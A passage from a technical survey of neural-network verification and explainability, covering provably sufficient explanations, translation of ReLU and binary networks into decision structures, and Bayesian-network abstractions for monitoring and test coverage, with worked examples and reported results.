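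### Sizes and times

Bassan and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The sizes below are the average number of pixels in an explanation when the search stops at the time limit. The running times come from a separate comparison over 100 images.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 7 fully connected, 200 neurons each | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected |
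| Pixels per image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Largest change to a free pixel | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Time limit | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Size, original network only | 408.7 | 448.7 | 502.4 |
| Size, with merging | 204.4 | 308.2 | 230.6 |
| Running time, original network only | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Running time, with merging | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |

Merging cuts the running time by 36% to 56%. The explanations are smaller only because the faster search processes more features before the time limit. Without a time limit, the search finds the same explanation with or without merging.

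The merged network can be too small or too large. On MNIST, explanations shrank from 507 pixels with 10% of the neurons to 286 with 50%, then grew to 373 with 90%, because the small networks failed to prove many true cases and the large ones ran out of time. Changing the network's size during the search gave explanations of 204 pixels, fewer than with any fixed size tested. On CIFAR-10, explanations shrank from 851 pixels with 10% of the neurons to 312 with 70%, then hardly changed. For traffic signs, an average query took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%.

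Two faster methods that rely on sampling, Anchors and SIS, were much less reliable. At most 25% of their explanations were sufficient on any dataset, and on CIFAR-10 only 3% and 0% were, respectively. Anchors is designed only to make it highly probable that the prediction stays the same under sampled changes, so its failure on a worst-case test is unsurprising, but its explanations are not guarantees. On the traffic signs, 93% of the pixels in the proved explanations lay on the annotated sign, compared with 60% for Anchors.

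### Linear bounds instead of merging

Boumazouza and colleagues keep the whole network and use linear bounds like those in the previous section. For each rival class, they bound how far its score can exceed the predicted class's score. Because the bound is linear, each free feature adds at most a fixed amount to it, and these amounts can be summed. The method can therefore free many features at once, as long as no rival's total exceeds its margin. Testing the features separately would not justify freeing them together. In the example, either feature can be free on its own, but not both.

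The baseline for comparison was VeriX+, an earlier system that uses the exact verifier Marabou. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, the new method found explanations of 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+ found explanations of 338 features in 185 seconds. On a fully connected network, the new method's explanations were larger, with 333 features compared with 313 for VeriX+. On a residual network for CIFAR-10, VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory, while the new method finished on every image it processed, taking about 32 minutes per image. However, its average explanation still included more than half of the 1,024 pixels.

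These explanations are sufficient, but they are minimal only relative to the linear bounds. An explanation may include an unnecessary feature because the bounds are too loose to prove that it can be left out.

### When the verifier runs out of time

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2025) defines an optimal robust explanation as a sufficient one in which every feature has a counterexample showing it is needed. Finding these counterexamples is often impractical. The usual search keeps a feature whenever the verifier times out, so its result is sufficient but may contain many unnecessary features.

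The usual search took about four hours per image on a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. It returned 452 pixels on average. It found no counterexamples, so it included each of those pixels because a query timed out.

Their alternative sorts features into those the verifier can free, those with a counterexample, and those that remain unknown. It lets the unknowns vary during later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same three images, it took 74 minutes on average and returned 457 pixels, 207 of them with a counterexample. However, these counterexamples are weaker evidence than the original definition requires, because the unknowns change in them too. In the paper's nine-feature example, the usual search frees a feature for which the new search reports a counterexample.

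*On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety of AI* (Falconmore, 2022) uses "optimal" differently, to mean the sufficient explanation with the lowest total cost. If every word has the same cost, this is the explanation with the fewest words. Falconmore used the method to look for bias in text classifiers and to find the fewest words that would make an Anchors explanation provably sufficient.

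### Probabilistic explanations

An explanation with hundreds of pixels is too long for most people to use. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, cite the limits of human cognition as the reason to want shorter ones, even at some cost in rigour. A probabilistic explanation requires only that the prediction usually stays the same. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set S δ-relevant if

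P( f(x′) = f(x) | x′ agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ,

where the free features are independent and uniformly distributed. Here δ is the required probability of agreement, not the chance of a misleading test as in the first section.

In the example, y is at least 1 only when x1 ≥ 0.5 + 0.9·x2, a triangle that covers 13.9% of the square. With no features fixed, the prediction "below 1" therefore holds with probability 0.861. This exceeds δ = 0.85, so the explanation shrinks from one feature to the empty set, although an adversary can still make the prediction fail by choosing (1, 0).

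Allowing exceptions makes the problem harder to solve exactly. Wäldchen and colleagues studied logic circuits, which ReLU networks can imitate, and proved that for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. The NP part comes from searching through the possible sets, and the PP part from calculating, for each set, what share of the free features' values preserve the prediction. At δ = 1, checking a set is easier because a single counterexample rules it out.

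Most of the checking can be done by sampling. If the test only has to distinguish a probability of at least δ from one below δ − γ, 2·ln(3)/γ² samples (220 for γ = 0.1) give the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, and repeating the test makes it more reliable. Finding a small set of features is still hard. Returning all d features gives a set at most d times larger than the smallest one. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α > 0, even with the gap γ, so no fast method is guaranteed to do much better in the worst case.

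The greedy search also loses its guarantee, because fixing more features can make the prediction less certain. At the input (0.75, 0.3), y is 0.96. With δ = 0.8, the greedy search removes neither feature, because fixing only x1 gives a probability of 0.72 and fixing only x2 gives 0.77. But fixing neither gives 0.86, which is enough. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call the greedy result locally minimal. In their experiments, it was quick to compute and usually had no smaller subset that was also sufficient. But they tested simpler models, such as decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, so these findings may not hold for neural networks.

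### What a sufficient explanation leaves out

A sufficient explanation covers only inputs that share the fixed values. The proof for {x1} applies only when x1 is exactly 0.3. On MNIST, an explanation of 204 pixels applies only to images that match the original at all 204 and differ from it by at most 0.01 elsewhere. Each explanation therefore covers almost none of the network's possible inputs, and every new image needs a new search.

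It also lists features without showing why they matter. In the example, y is never more than 2·x1, so any x1 below 0.5 guarantees the prediction. That rule is more informative than {x1} and covers half the input space, but the search does not produce it. A feature missing from the list may still matter, since {x2} would have been an equally good answer.

The chosen range can change the explanation. If each feature in the example may move by at most 0.3, y stays at or below 0.66 and the minimal explanation is empty. If each may move by 0.4, y can reach 1.04 and the explanation needs a feature. On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues found that the average explanation grew from 59 to 219 pixels as the allowed change rose from 0.007 to 0.012. A short explanation may therefore mean only that the range was small. An explanation contains the features that the network's robustness depends on within that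 range, so it is empty if no allowed change alters the prediction, however the network arrived at that prediction.

The range usually also includes combinations of values that never occur. If real inputs to the example network always had x2 at least as large as x1, y would never exceed 0.2 and no feature would need fixing. The search would still return one, because it lets x1 and x2 vary independently. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) shows that ignoring such links between features can add superfluous features to explanations and produce exponentially many explanations, some of them redundant. It proposes definitions that take the links into account, but using them requires knowing the links, which is difficult for the pixels of a photograph.

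## Exact translation into decision diagrams and logic circuits

An exact translation describes a network on every input instead of explaining one prediction at a time. For a ReLU network, the result is a decision tree with an affine function at each leaf. For a network that computes only with zeros and ones, it is a logic circuit. Both reproduce the network's outputs exactly, so anything true of their input-output behavior is also true of the network's, but their size is a drawback.

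### A ReLU network as a set of affine functions

The inputs that produce a given pattern of active and inactive ReLUs satisfy one linear inequality per ReLU, so they form a region with flat sides. Within that region the network computes a single affine function. A ReLU network is therefore a finite set of affine functions, each valid on one region.

The example network y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 − 0.8·x2) has two ReLUs and so four possible patterns. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, only three of them occur:

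- If x1 ≥ x2, both neurons are active and y = 2·x1 − 1.8·x2.
- If 0.8·x2 ≤ x1 < x2, only h2 is active and y = x1 − 0.8·x2.
- If x1 < 0.8·x2, neither neuron is active and y = 0.

The remaining pattern, with only h1 active, needs x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < 0.8·x2, which is impossible unless x2 is negative.

Suppose the property is "y is below 1". If a verifier finds it false, it returns one counterexample, but the three formulas give all of them. Only the first formula can reach 1, and it does so everywhere in the triangle x1 ≥ 0.5 + 0.9·x2 from the previous section.

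### Building the tree by symbolic execution

*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) derives such formulas by symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols such as x1 instead of numbers. The procedure tracks the part of the network still to be run, the current values as an affine function of the original inputs, and a list of conditions on those inputs. At a weighted sum, it updates the affine function. At a ReLU, it splits into two cases. One case adds the condition that the ReLU's input is at least 0 and keeps the value, and the other adds the opposite condition and sets the value to 0. Once the whole network has been run, the affine function becomes a leaf.

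In the example, the first test is whether x1 − x2 ≥ 0, and both branches then test whether x1 − 0.8·x2 ≥ 0. This gives four leaves, but inputs in the square can reach only three of them. Schlüter and colleagues call the result a typed affine decision structure and prove that it computes the same function as the network. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already proposed translating ReLU networks into ordinary programs for symbolic execution, but warned that networks with thousands of neurons were far too large for the available tools.

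Users can also do arithmetic on these structures. Subtracting one from another gives a third that shows exactly where the two networks differ and by how much. Schlüter and colleagues trained two small networks on a continuous version of "exclusive or", where the training data fix the output only at the four corners of a square. The networks differed by more than 0.3 in eight regions, all near the centre of the square. With the outputs rounded to 0 or 1, the networks agreed at the centre and differed mainly along the borders between the classes.

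The comparison takes time proportional to the product of the two structures' sizes. Proving two networks equivalent is still computationally hard, because the structures can be exponentially larger than the networks.

### Removing impossible paths

A tree that splits at every ReLU has 2^n leaves for n ReLUs, but many of its paths have contradictory conditions. *Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) finds these paths with linear programs, which can be solved in polynomial time. The search starts at the root, because every continuation of an impossible path is also impossible. In a network with 40 ReLUs, ruling out one branch after ten tests removes about a billion leaves. The search also stores an input that reaches each node. That input satisfies one outcome of the next test, so only the other outcome needs a new linear program.

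Schlüter tried this on 3,000 small networks trained on six datasets. Every architecture had impossible paths, and they became more common in deeper layers.

One of Schlüter's case studies is a network with four hidden layers of ten neurons each, which predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with 83.5% accuracy. Splitting at every ReLU would give about 10^12 paths. Schlüter limited the inputs to a box around typical values and built one tree with the person's sex set to male and another with it set to female. After pruning, the trees had 81,803 and 10,789 nodes.

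The difference between the two trees has 808,713 nodes and describes every input in the box for which changing only the person's sex changes the prediction. This happened for about 13% of the people in the test set, even though the network was trained with a penalty for unfairness. Running the network twice on each person would give the same percentage without a tree, but the tree also gives the exact regions where the prediction changes, including those with no test data.

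### How the number of regions grows

With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer divides the plane along a line. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the k-th line adds at most k regions. A layer of n neurons therefore creates at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For ten neurons the limit is 56 regions, compared with 1,024 possible on/off patterns.

More inputs allow more regions. With d inputs and n neurons, the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) to C(n, d), which equals 2^n when d is at least n. This explains why, as Schlüter also found, impossible paths appear in the first layer only when it has more neurons than there are inputs. The example network has two inputs and two first-layer neurons, and its fourth pattern occurs if negative inputs are allowed, for instance at (−0.9, −1).

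Depth can increase the number of linear pieces much faster than width. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying it to its own output gives two such peaks, and each further application doubles the number of pieces. Twenty layers of two neurons can therefore produce 2^20 pieces, or about a million, while a single layer of 40 neurons produces at most 41. Growth is slower in typical networks, where, according to research that Schlüter cites, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

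Networks that classify images are difficult to translate because they have so many inputs. Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, studied handwritten digits with 784 pixels. They compressed each image to a few numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. They then trained a network with five layers of ten neurons on those numbers. With two numbers per image, the decision structure for the neighbourhood of one image had 51 nodes, but the network's accuracy was only 46%. With six numbers, accuracy rose to 74%, and the structure for another image's neighbourhood had about 4,600 nodes. The same network without compression reached 91%.

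A robustness proof on the compressed inputs also holds for full images, but only for a network that includes the compression step. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales less well than the leading verifiers.

### Compiling a neuron into a decision diagram

A neural network computes a logical formula if every input is 0 or 1 and every neuron outputs 1 when its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A binary decision diagram represents such a formula as a graph. Each node tests one input and has one outgoing edge for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends at a leaf marked 0 or 1. In an ordered diagram, all paths test the inputs in the same order, and paths that need the same remaining tests share nodes.

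Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron with three inputs that outputs 1 when

1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

The neuron outputs 1 if A and B are both 1, or if at least one of them is 1 and C is 0. The simpler condition A + B − C ≥ 1 gives the same output in all eight cases, and its whole-number weights make the diagram easy to build. We test A, then B, and keep only the running total, because it doesn't matter whether a total of 1 came from A or from B. After both tests, a total of 0 leads to output 0 and a total of 2 leads to output 1. Only a total of 1 requires a test of C. The diagram has four nodes: one for A, two for B and one for C.

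With whole-number weights, the number of nodes is at most proportional to n·W, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. With arbitrary real weights, few totals may coincide, and the general upper bound grows as 2^(n/2). Rounding the weights therefore helps keep the diagram small. Shi and colleagues trained single neurons to tell 0 from 1 in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. Accuracy was 98.6% with two digits of precision in the weights and 97.8% with one. With five digits, all ten attempts to build a diagram ran out of memory.

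*BDD4BNN* (2021) uses networks whose weights also take only two values. A neuron's output then depends only on how many of its inputs match the signs of their weights, so a diagram for 256 inputs needs at most 1 + 2 + … + 256 = 32,896 nodes.

### Composing the layers

Connecting the neurons' diagrams the way the neurons are connected gives a circuit for the whole network, but this circuit may be hard to analyse. Shi and colleagues therefore convert it into a sentential decision diagram, which generalises the ordered diagram and can be exponentially smaller. They combine diagrams at each logic gate, working from the inputs to the output. Combining two diagrams takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, so a long series of combinations can still take exponential time.

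In the final circuit, no two inputs to an AND gate depend on the same variable, and at most one input to an OR gate is true at a time. We can therefore count the satisfying assignments by multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates, without counting any assignment twice.

### Questions that become cheap

Counting is easiest to see on the diagram for the three-input neuron. The share of assignments that lead from a node to output 1 is the average of the shares for its two successors. This share is 1/2 at the C node, 1/4 at the B node reached when A is 0, and 3/4 at the B node reached when A is 1. The average for the two B nodes is 1/2, so the neuron outputs 1 for four of the eight assignments. To count violations of a property, we first combine the network's diagram with a diagram of the input-output pairs that violate the property. The count is exact even when violations are so rare that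 random sampling would probably miss them.

Computing exact robustness also takes a single pass. The robustness of an input is the smallest number of its values that must be flipped to change the output. At each node, it is the smaller of two numbers: the flips needed after following the input's actual value, and one more than the flips needed after following the other value. For A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, the robustness is 2.

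Compilation also makes sufficient explanations easier to find. It is co-NP-complete to check on the network itself whether fixing a set of features determines the output. On a compiled diagram, we can do this in time proportional to the diagram's size, by substituting the fixed values and checking whether the output is constant.

Shi and colleagues applied these methods to small convolutional networks with two filters and a single output neuron. A network that distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy compiled to 5,900 nodes. For one image of a 0, three white pixels were a sufficient explanation, meaning that they guaranteed the classification whatever the other 253 pixels were. They filled in those 253 pixels to look like a 1, and the network still classified the image as a 0, so the correct explanation exposed a serious weakness in the network.

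They also compared two networks with the same architecture that distinguish 1 from 2 and differ only in their random starting weights:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all 2^256 images | 11.77 flips | 3.62 flips |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 flips | 2.61 flips |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 flips | 13 flips |

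The accuracies are close, but Network 1 is much more robust on average over all 2^256 images. These averages are exact, which no test set could provide, but they mostly measure robustness on random noise, because almost all of the images are noise. On real digits, Network 1's advantage is less than two flips.

### Networks designed as circuits

A trained network doesn't need to be compiled if it is already a circuit. In a logic-gate network, every node is a gate with two inputs, such as AND or XOR, and training chooses one of the 16 possible gates for each node. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes how this works. Each gate has a smooth version that accepts values between 0 and 1, such as a·b for "a AND b", and each node learns a probability for every gate. After training, each node keeps only its most probable gate.

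Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five tables of personal data, including credit and census records. They checked the networks for fairness, meaning that if a network is sufficiently confident about one person, it must give the same answer for anyone who differs only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity. They wrote two copies of the network and the negated property as one logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. If none exist, the property holds for every pair of inputs.

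Within eight hours, the solver found the lowest confidence level at which each network was fair, except on the German credit data, where it timed out on most networks with more than 100 gates per layer. Adding output gates slowed the solver much more than adding gates to earlier layers, because extra output gates made the confidence scale finer.

These networks lost little or no accuracy on such data. Most matched or exceeded the accuracy of the conventional networks in an earlier study of the same properties. On census income, the best configuration in one comparison reached 83.4%, about the same as Schlüter's ReLU network, although the two used different features. However, the inputs were simple. The authors also divided each numerical feature into at most 20 intervals, so the network cannot distinguish two people in the same intervals. They left verification on complex images for future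 work.

A SAT solver finds one violation or proves that none exists, but it does not count violations. SAT solving therefore usually scales better than compiling a diagram, which has to support many different questions.

In 2024, Benamira and colleagues introduced truth-table networks, a related design built from small logic circuits. A unit that reads eight binary inputs has a truth table of only 256 rows, so a computer can list its output for every possible input. Kresse and colleagues note that earlier verification of these networks covered only local robustness.

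### What a large diagram explains

Schlüter and colleagues consider their structures as understandable as decision trees, and describe the translation as trading size for transparency. Their view is reasonable for a single prediction. In the census network, an input passes through at most 40 tests on the ReLUs and arrives at one affine function. But each test may involve every input feature, so a test on an uncompressed image of a digit could have 784 coefficients. A slightly different image may also follow another path to another function.

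The whole tree has 808,713 nodes, too many for anyone to read. To show where the census network was unfair, Schlüter plotted two inputs at a time and fixed the others at one person's values. In the worst of these plots, which varied age and weekly working hours, changing the person's sex changed the prediction over 72% of the area. A tree fitted approximately to the network's outputs could be much smaller, but it would no longer be guaranteed to match the network exactly.

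Large diagrams are more useful for answering specific questions. Shi and colleagues used their 5,900-node diagram to examine how each pixel affects the choice between 0 and 1. Most pixels could push the answer in only one direction, which suggests fairly simple behaviour. Many pixels along the right and bottom edges had no effect because no filter reached them. Another block of pixels nearer the middle had no effect because the network's output did not depend on the filter result computed from them.

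## Bayesian networks built from hidden features

An exact diagram grows with the number of different ways the neural network can behave. A Bayesian network can stay small even when the neural network is large, because it records only how often a few internal states occur together on a dataset. It gives probabilities, which can be wrong even for that dataset.

### Variables, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network consists of random variables, arrows between them that never form a cycle, and a probability table for each variable. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. The variable's table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. To get the probability of a complete set of values, we multiply the matching entry from each table.

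Consider the example network y = h1 + h2, with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.8·x2), and suppose both inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. We call an input "low" below 0.5 and "high" otherwise, and record whether each hidden neuron is positive or zero. The two inputs have no parents, and each is high with probability 0.5. Both hidden neurons have x1 and x2 as parents:

| x1 | x2 | P(h1 positive) | P(h2 positive) |
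|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| high | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | high | 0 | 0.025 |
| high | high | 0.5 | 0.775 |

These tables support inference in both directions. Going forwards, h2 is positive with probability 0.6 overall, but if x1 is high, this rises to the average of 1 and 0.775, or about 0.89. Going backwards, h1 is positive with probability 0.5, and the probability that h1 is positive and x1 is high is 0.25·1 + 0.25·0.5 = 0.375. So if h1 is positive, x1 is high with probability 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. Both calculations are exact for this network.

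### Building the tables from a neural network

In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) build a Bayesian network from a trained neural network and a dataset. They run the dataset through the neural network and record each neuron's weighted sum, before the activation function, in the chosen layers. One of these layers has 42 neurons. If a node in the Bayesian network had all 42 as parents, even splitting each neuron's values into just positive and zero would give 2^42 combinations, or about 4 trillion.

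They therefore replace the neurons with a few hidden features, each a weighted sum of the layer's values plus a constant. One way to find these features is principal component analysis (PCA), which Nolte and colleagues used to compress images of digits. The other is independent component analysis (ICA), which makes the components as statistically independent as possible.

In the example network, one combination of the sums inside h1 and h2 accounts for 99.7% of their variance, so PCA could replace both neurons with one feature. But that feature alone would not always show whether h1 is active, so a direction with little variance can still matter. Berthier and colleagues argue that features carry more meaning than neurons, but they did not test whether people can tell what the extracted features represent.

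The next step is discretisation, which divides each feature's range into intervals. The uniform method uses intervals of equal width, and the quantile method uses intervals that contain equal numbers of training inputs. Both can add an open interval at each end for values outside the range seen in training. A third method estimates the density of the training values along the feature and puts boundaries at pronounced dips and where the density crosses a chosen minimum.

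Each feature then becomes a variable, with every feature of the previous chosen layer as a parent. Earlier layers have no direct effect, much as a Markov chain's next state depends only on its current one. The table entries come from counting. If F is a combination of intervals for all the previous layer's features, then

P(feature in interval k | F) = (inputs in the dataset with F and interval k) / (inputs in the dataset with F).

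The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with five intervals each give 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations, and each feature in the next layer needs a table with a row for each combination. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so more than 99% of the rows would have no data. Three features give only 125 rows, or 480 images per row on average. The model is therefore practical only with a few coarse features per layer.

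### Patterns the network cannot produce

The model has no arrows between features of the same layer, so it treats h1 and h2 as independent once each input is fixed as low or high. In the real network, however, h2 is never zero when h1 is positive.

The Bayesian network nevertheless gives this pattern a positive probability. If both inputs are low, it calculates 0.5·0.4 = 0.2, and if both are high, 0.5·0.225 = 0.1125. The other two rows contribute nothing. Each row has probability 0.25, so the total is 0.25·(0.2 + 0.1125), or about 7.8%. The remaining patterns are off by the same amount:

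| Pattern | Neural network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 50% | 42.2% |
| Only h2 positive | 10% | 17.8% |
| Both zero | 40% | 32.2% |
| Only h1 positive | 0% | 7.8% |

The error arises because "low" and "high" leave out details of the inputs that affect both neurons. More data would not help, because every table entry here is already exact. Dividing each input into four intervals instead of two reduces the 7.8% to 2.3%, but the tables then need 16 rows instead of four. An arrow from h1 to h2 would remove the error in this example, but it would give h2 an extra parent. In a layer with many features, such arrows would make the tables much larger.

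The error also spreads to later layers. Suppose we add a variable for whether y is at least 1, with h1 and h2 as parents. The true probability that y is at least 1 is 13.9%. When both neurons are positive, y reaches 1 with probability 0.278, and otherwise it never does. In the Bayesian network, the case where both are positive therefore contributes 0.278 × 42.2%, or 11.7%. The network also needs an entry for "only h1 positive", where the counting formula divides zero by zero. If the software fills in 0, the total stays at 11.7%, and if it fills in 1/2, the total rises to 15.6%.

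### What the lemma guarantees

Berthier and colleagues state one lemma about the model, that every input in the dataset has a probability above zero. This is true because each input adds at least one to every count used to calculate its own probability. They call the abstraction sound on this basis, but the word means less here than for merged networks, because the lemma does not show that a property of the Bayesian network also holds for the neural network.

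The example shows how such a property can fail. At (0.45, 0.55), x1 is low, x2 is high and h2 is slightly positive. This combination has a probability of only 0.6%, so a random dataset of 100 inputs contains no such input about 53% of the time. The resulting table wrongly shows h2 as always zero when x1 is low and x2 is high.

In *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*, Alshareef (2023) suggests that the smaller model might make verification more scalable, but leaves open whether and how a result about that model could be applied to the original network. Applying it would probably require a measure of how much information the abstraction loses, which none of these papers provides.

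### Monitoring a network in use

Berthier and colleagues propose, but do not test, a monitor that flags any new input to which the Bayesian network gives probability zero. By the lemma, it never flags an input from the dataset, but it can flag ordinary new ones, such as (0.45, 0.55) in the example. These false alarms become more likely as the tables get sparser.

Box-based monitors are simpler. According to Alshareef, those of Henzinger and colleagues and of Cheng record bounds on the neuron values seen in training and check new inputs against them. Lukina and colleagues added a distance measure, so the monitor can also measure how unusual an input is. Boxes around the values in the example would flag an input with x1 = 1.3 but not (0.45, 0.55), whose values are each within their usual range. A Bayesian network with open end intervals can flag both, since it also records which values occur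 together in neighbouring layers. With either method, an alarm shows that the input is unusual, but the neural network's answer may still be correct.

Berthier and colleagues suggest detecting a change in the whole stream of inputs by fitting new tables to recent data and comparing them with the originals. They do not say how large a difference should count as a change. Chance alone can cause large differences in rows with little data. If a row has only ten inputs, an entry of 0.5 typically varies by about 0.16 from one sample to the next.

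In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks* (2022), Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues tested a related idea on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. They built Bayesian networks from two convolutional networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, using three features from each of three layers, and fitted each Bayesian network to 20,000 training images. Then they calculated the probabilities of 10,000 test images before and after each of six attacks, and measured the distance between the two lists of probabilities.

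The three distance measures highlighted in the paper showed a shift for every attack, except in some cases for the Carlini and Wagner attack. How the features were divided into intervals affected the results, but the feature extraction method made no noticeable difference. However, the experiment compares each attacked image with its own clean version, which the operator of a real system would not have. The paper also does not report how often ordinary variation would cause a false alarm, so the results show only that attacks affect the model's probabilities.

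### Measuring what a test set covers

The tables can also show which behaviours a set of tests has missed. Berthier and colleagues fit the tables to the test inputs and define two measures of test coverage. Feature coverage is the share of a feature's intervals whose probability is at least a small threshold ε, averaged over all features. Feature-dependence coverage is the corresponding share of entries in the conditional tables. An entry also counts as covered if no test reaches its interval, so that a missing interval lowers only feature coverage.

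In the example, the tests (0.9, 1), (0.3, 0.6) and (1, 0) give 100% feature coverage, because each input takes both low and high values across the tests, and each neuron takes both zero and positive values. The tables for h1 and h2 have eight entries each, counting both values of the neuron, and the tests fill only three entries in each table, so feature-dependence coverage is 37.5%.

Adding more tests can raise this to 13/16, or 81%, but no further. The other three entries describe combinations that cannot occur, such as h1 being positive when x1 is low and x2 is high. A zero in a conditional table may therefore mark a combination the network cannot produce, although Berthier and colleagues interpret it as a missing training example. A tester aiming for full coverage could search indefinitely for a test that does not exist.

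### Generating new tests

To fill the gaps, the authors extended DeepConcolic, a tool that alternates between running the network and solving equations about it. Each iteration has four steps when the goal is feature coverage:

1. Find an interval with probability below ε under the current tests.
2. Choose the existing test whose feature value is closest to one end of that interval.
3. Use a linear program to find the smallest change to the test that moves the feature into the interval. The size of a change is that of the most-altered pixel.
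4. Run the network on the new image, and keep the image if it is close enough to the original. If its label has changed, it counts as an adversarial example.

The features must be linear so that the third step can express the target interval as two linear inequalities. Max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values, are not linear, so the program requires them to select the same neurons as they did on the original image.

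The new image often misses its target. The published constraints for ReLUs are a more likely cause than the reduction to a few features, which the paper gives as the main cause. The inequalities for the feature itself are exact, but the ReLU constraints require only that the output is at least 0 and at least the neuron's weighted sum. If the target in the example were y ≥ 1, the program could leave the input (0.3, 0.6) unchanged and satisfy both constraints by setting h1 to 1. The real network would then give y = 0.

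The tool can keep an image that misses the target if it is closer to the target than the original was, since a later iteration may start from it. The tool was also tested with the layer's other features held at their original values. In 40 runs with this restriction, the new images were closer to their targets overall than in 40 runs without it, but they did not improve more on the original images. With a max-pooling layer, the restriction made hardly any difference.

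### How much coverage the tests gained

The main experiments used two small MNIST networks with about 98% accuracy. Each has one convolutional layer with eight filters, a layer of 42 neurons and an output layer of ten. One also has a max-pooling layer. There were 360 runs for each coverage measure, each with up to 100 iterations and starting from 10, 100 or 1,000 correctly classified images.

Between 10% and 60% of iterations targeting feature coverage produced a new test. Coverage often stayed level for many iterations because it rises only when a test reaches a new interval. Many runs targeting feature-dependence coverage stopped early, either because this measure had reached 100% while some feature intervals were still unreached, or because the tool had tried every available pair of target and starting image.

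The tool found most of its adversarial examples in the first 30 to 40 iterations, and mostly when the model included open end intervals, so looking for values outside the training range seems useful for finding errors. But the experiments do not show that a test set with higher feature coverage reveals more of a network's errors, and earlier research gives reason to doubt it. *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, by Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, cites a study that found no correlation between coverage of individual neurons and the number of misclassified natural inputs in a test set.

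Their own experiments, published in 2023, used larger networks for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Only two of 256 runs with the original measures reached full coverage within 100 iterations, and the median final coverage averaged about 87%. They therefore weighted each feature by importance and directed the tool to the most important ones first.

In one comparison on Fashion-MNIST, the original method reached two new intervals and raised coverage from 81.0% to 84.1%. The weighted method reached three and raised its own measure from 84.1% to 89.6%. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the weights change the score a given test set receives. The weighted method also found three adversarial examples, while the original found one. The additional interval is a small gain, and it comes from a single pair of runs.

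### Where the importance weights come from

The weights come from the 2022 study by Alshareef and colleagues. They take the recorded intervals for a set of training images and move one feature to a neighbouring interval in each. They then measure the distance between the Bayesian network's probabilities before and after the move. A feature with distance d has a weight of e^d divided by the sum of e^d over all features.

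This formula can turn large differences in distance into small differences in weight. In the paper's example with six features, the distances range from 0.142 to 0.448, but the weights range only from 0.14 to 0.19, close to the 0.167 that each feature would get if all were equally important.

The method also never runs the neural network on the changed values. In a related experiment, the authors moved one feature's intervals, refitted the tables and found that only the feature's own table and those of the next layer changed. The method guarantees that deeper layers are unaffected, because their features keep their recorded values and their tables don't depend on the changed feature, though the authors call this result surprising. These weights therefore describe the Bayesian network's sensitivity, and a feature with a high weight may have little influence on the neural network's decisions.

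### Using the Bayesian network as a classifier

Alshareef brings the model closer to the network's decisions by adding a variable for the image's label. In the first experiment, its parents are the features of the deepest chosen layer. The model has three layers and five intervals per feature, and its accuracy on 10,000 test images rises with the number of features:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
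| 3 features per layer | 82.9% | 71.5% |
| 4 features per layer | 91.7% | 78.2% |
| 5 features per layer | 97.7% | 88.0% |
| Original neural network | 97.8% | 89.0% |

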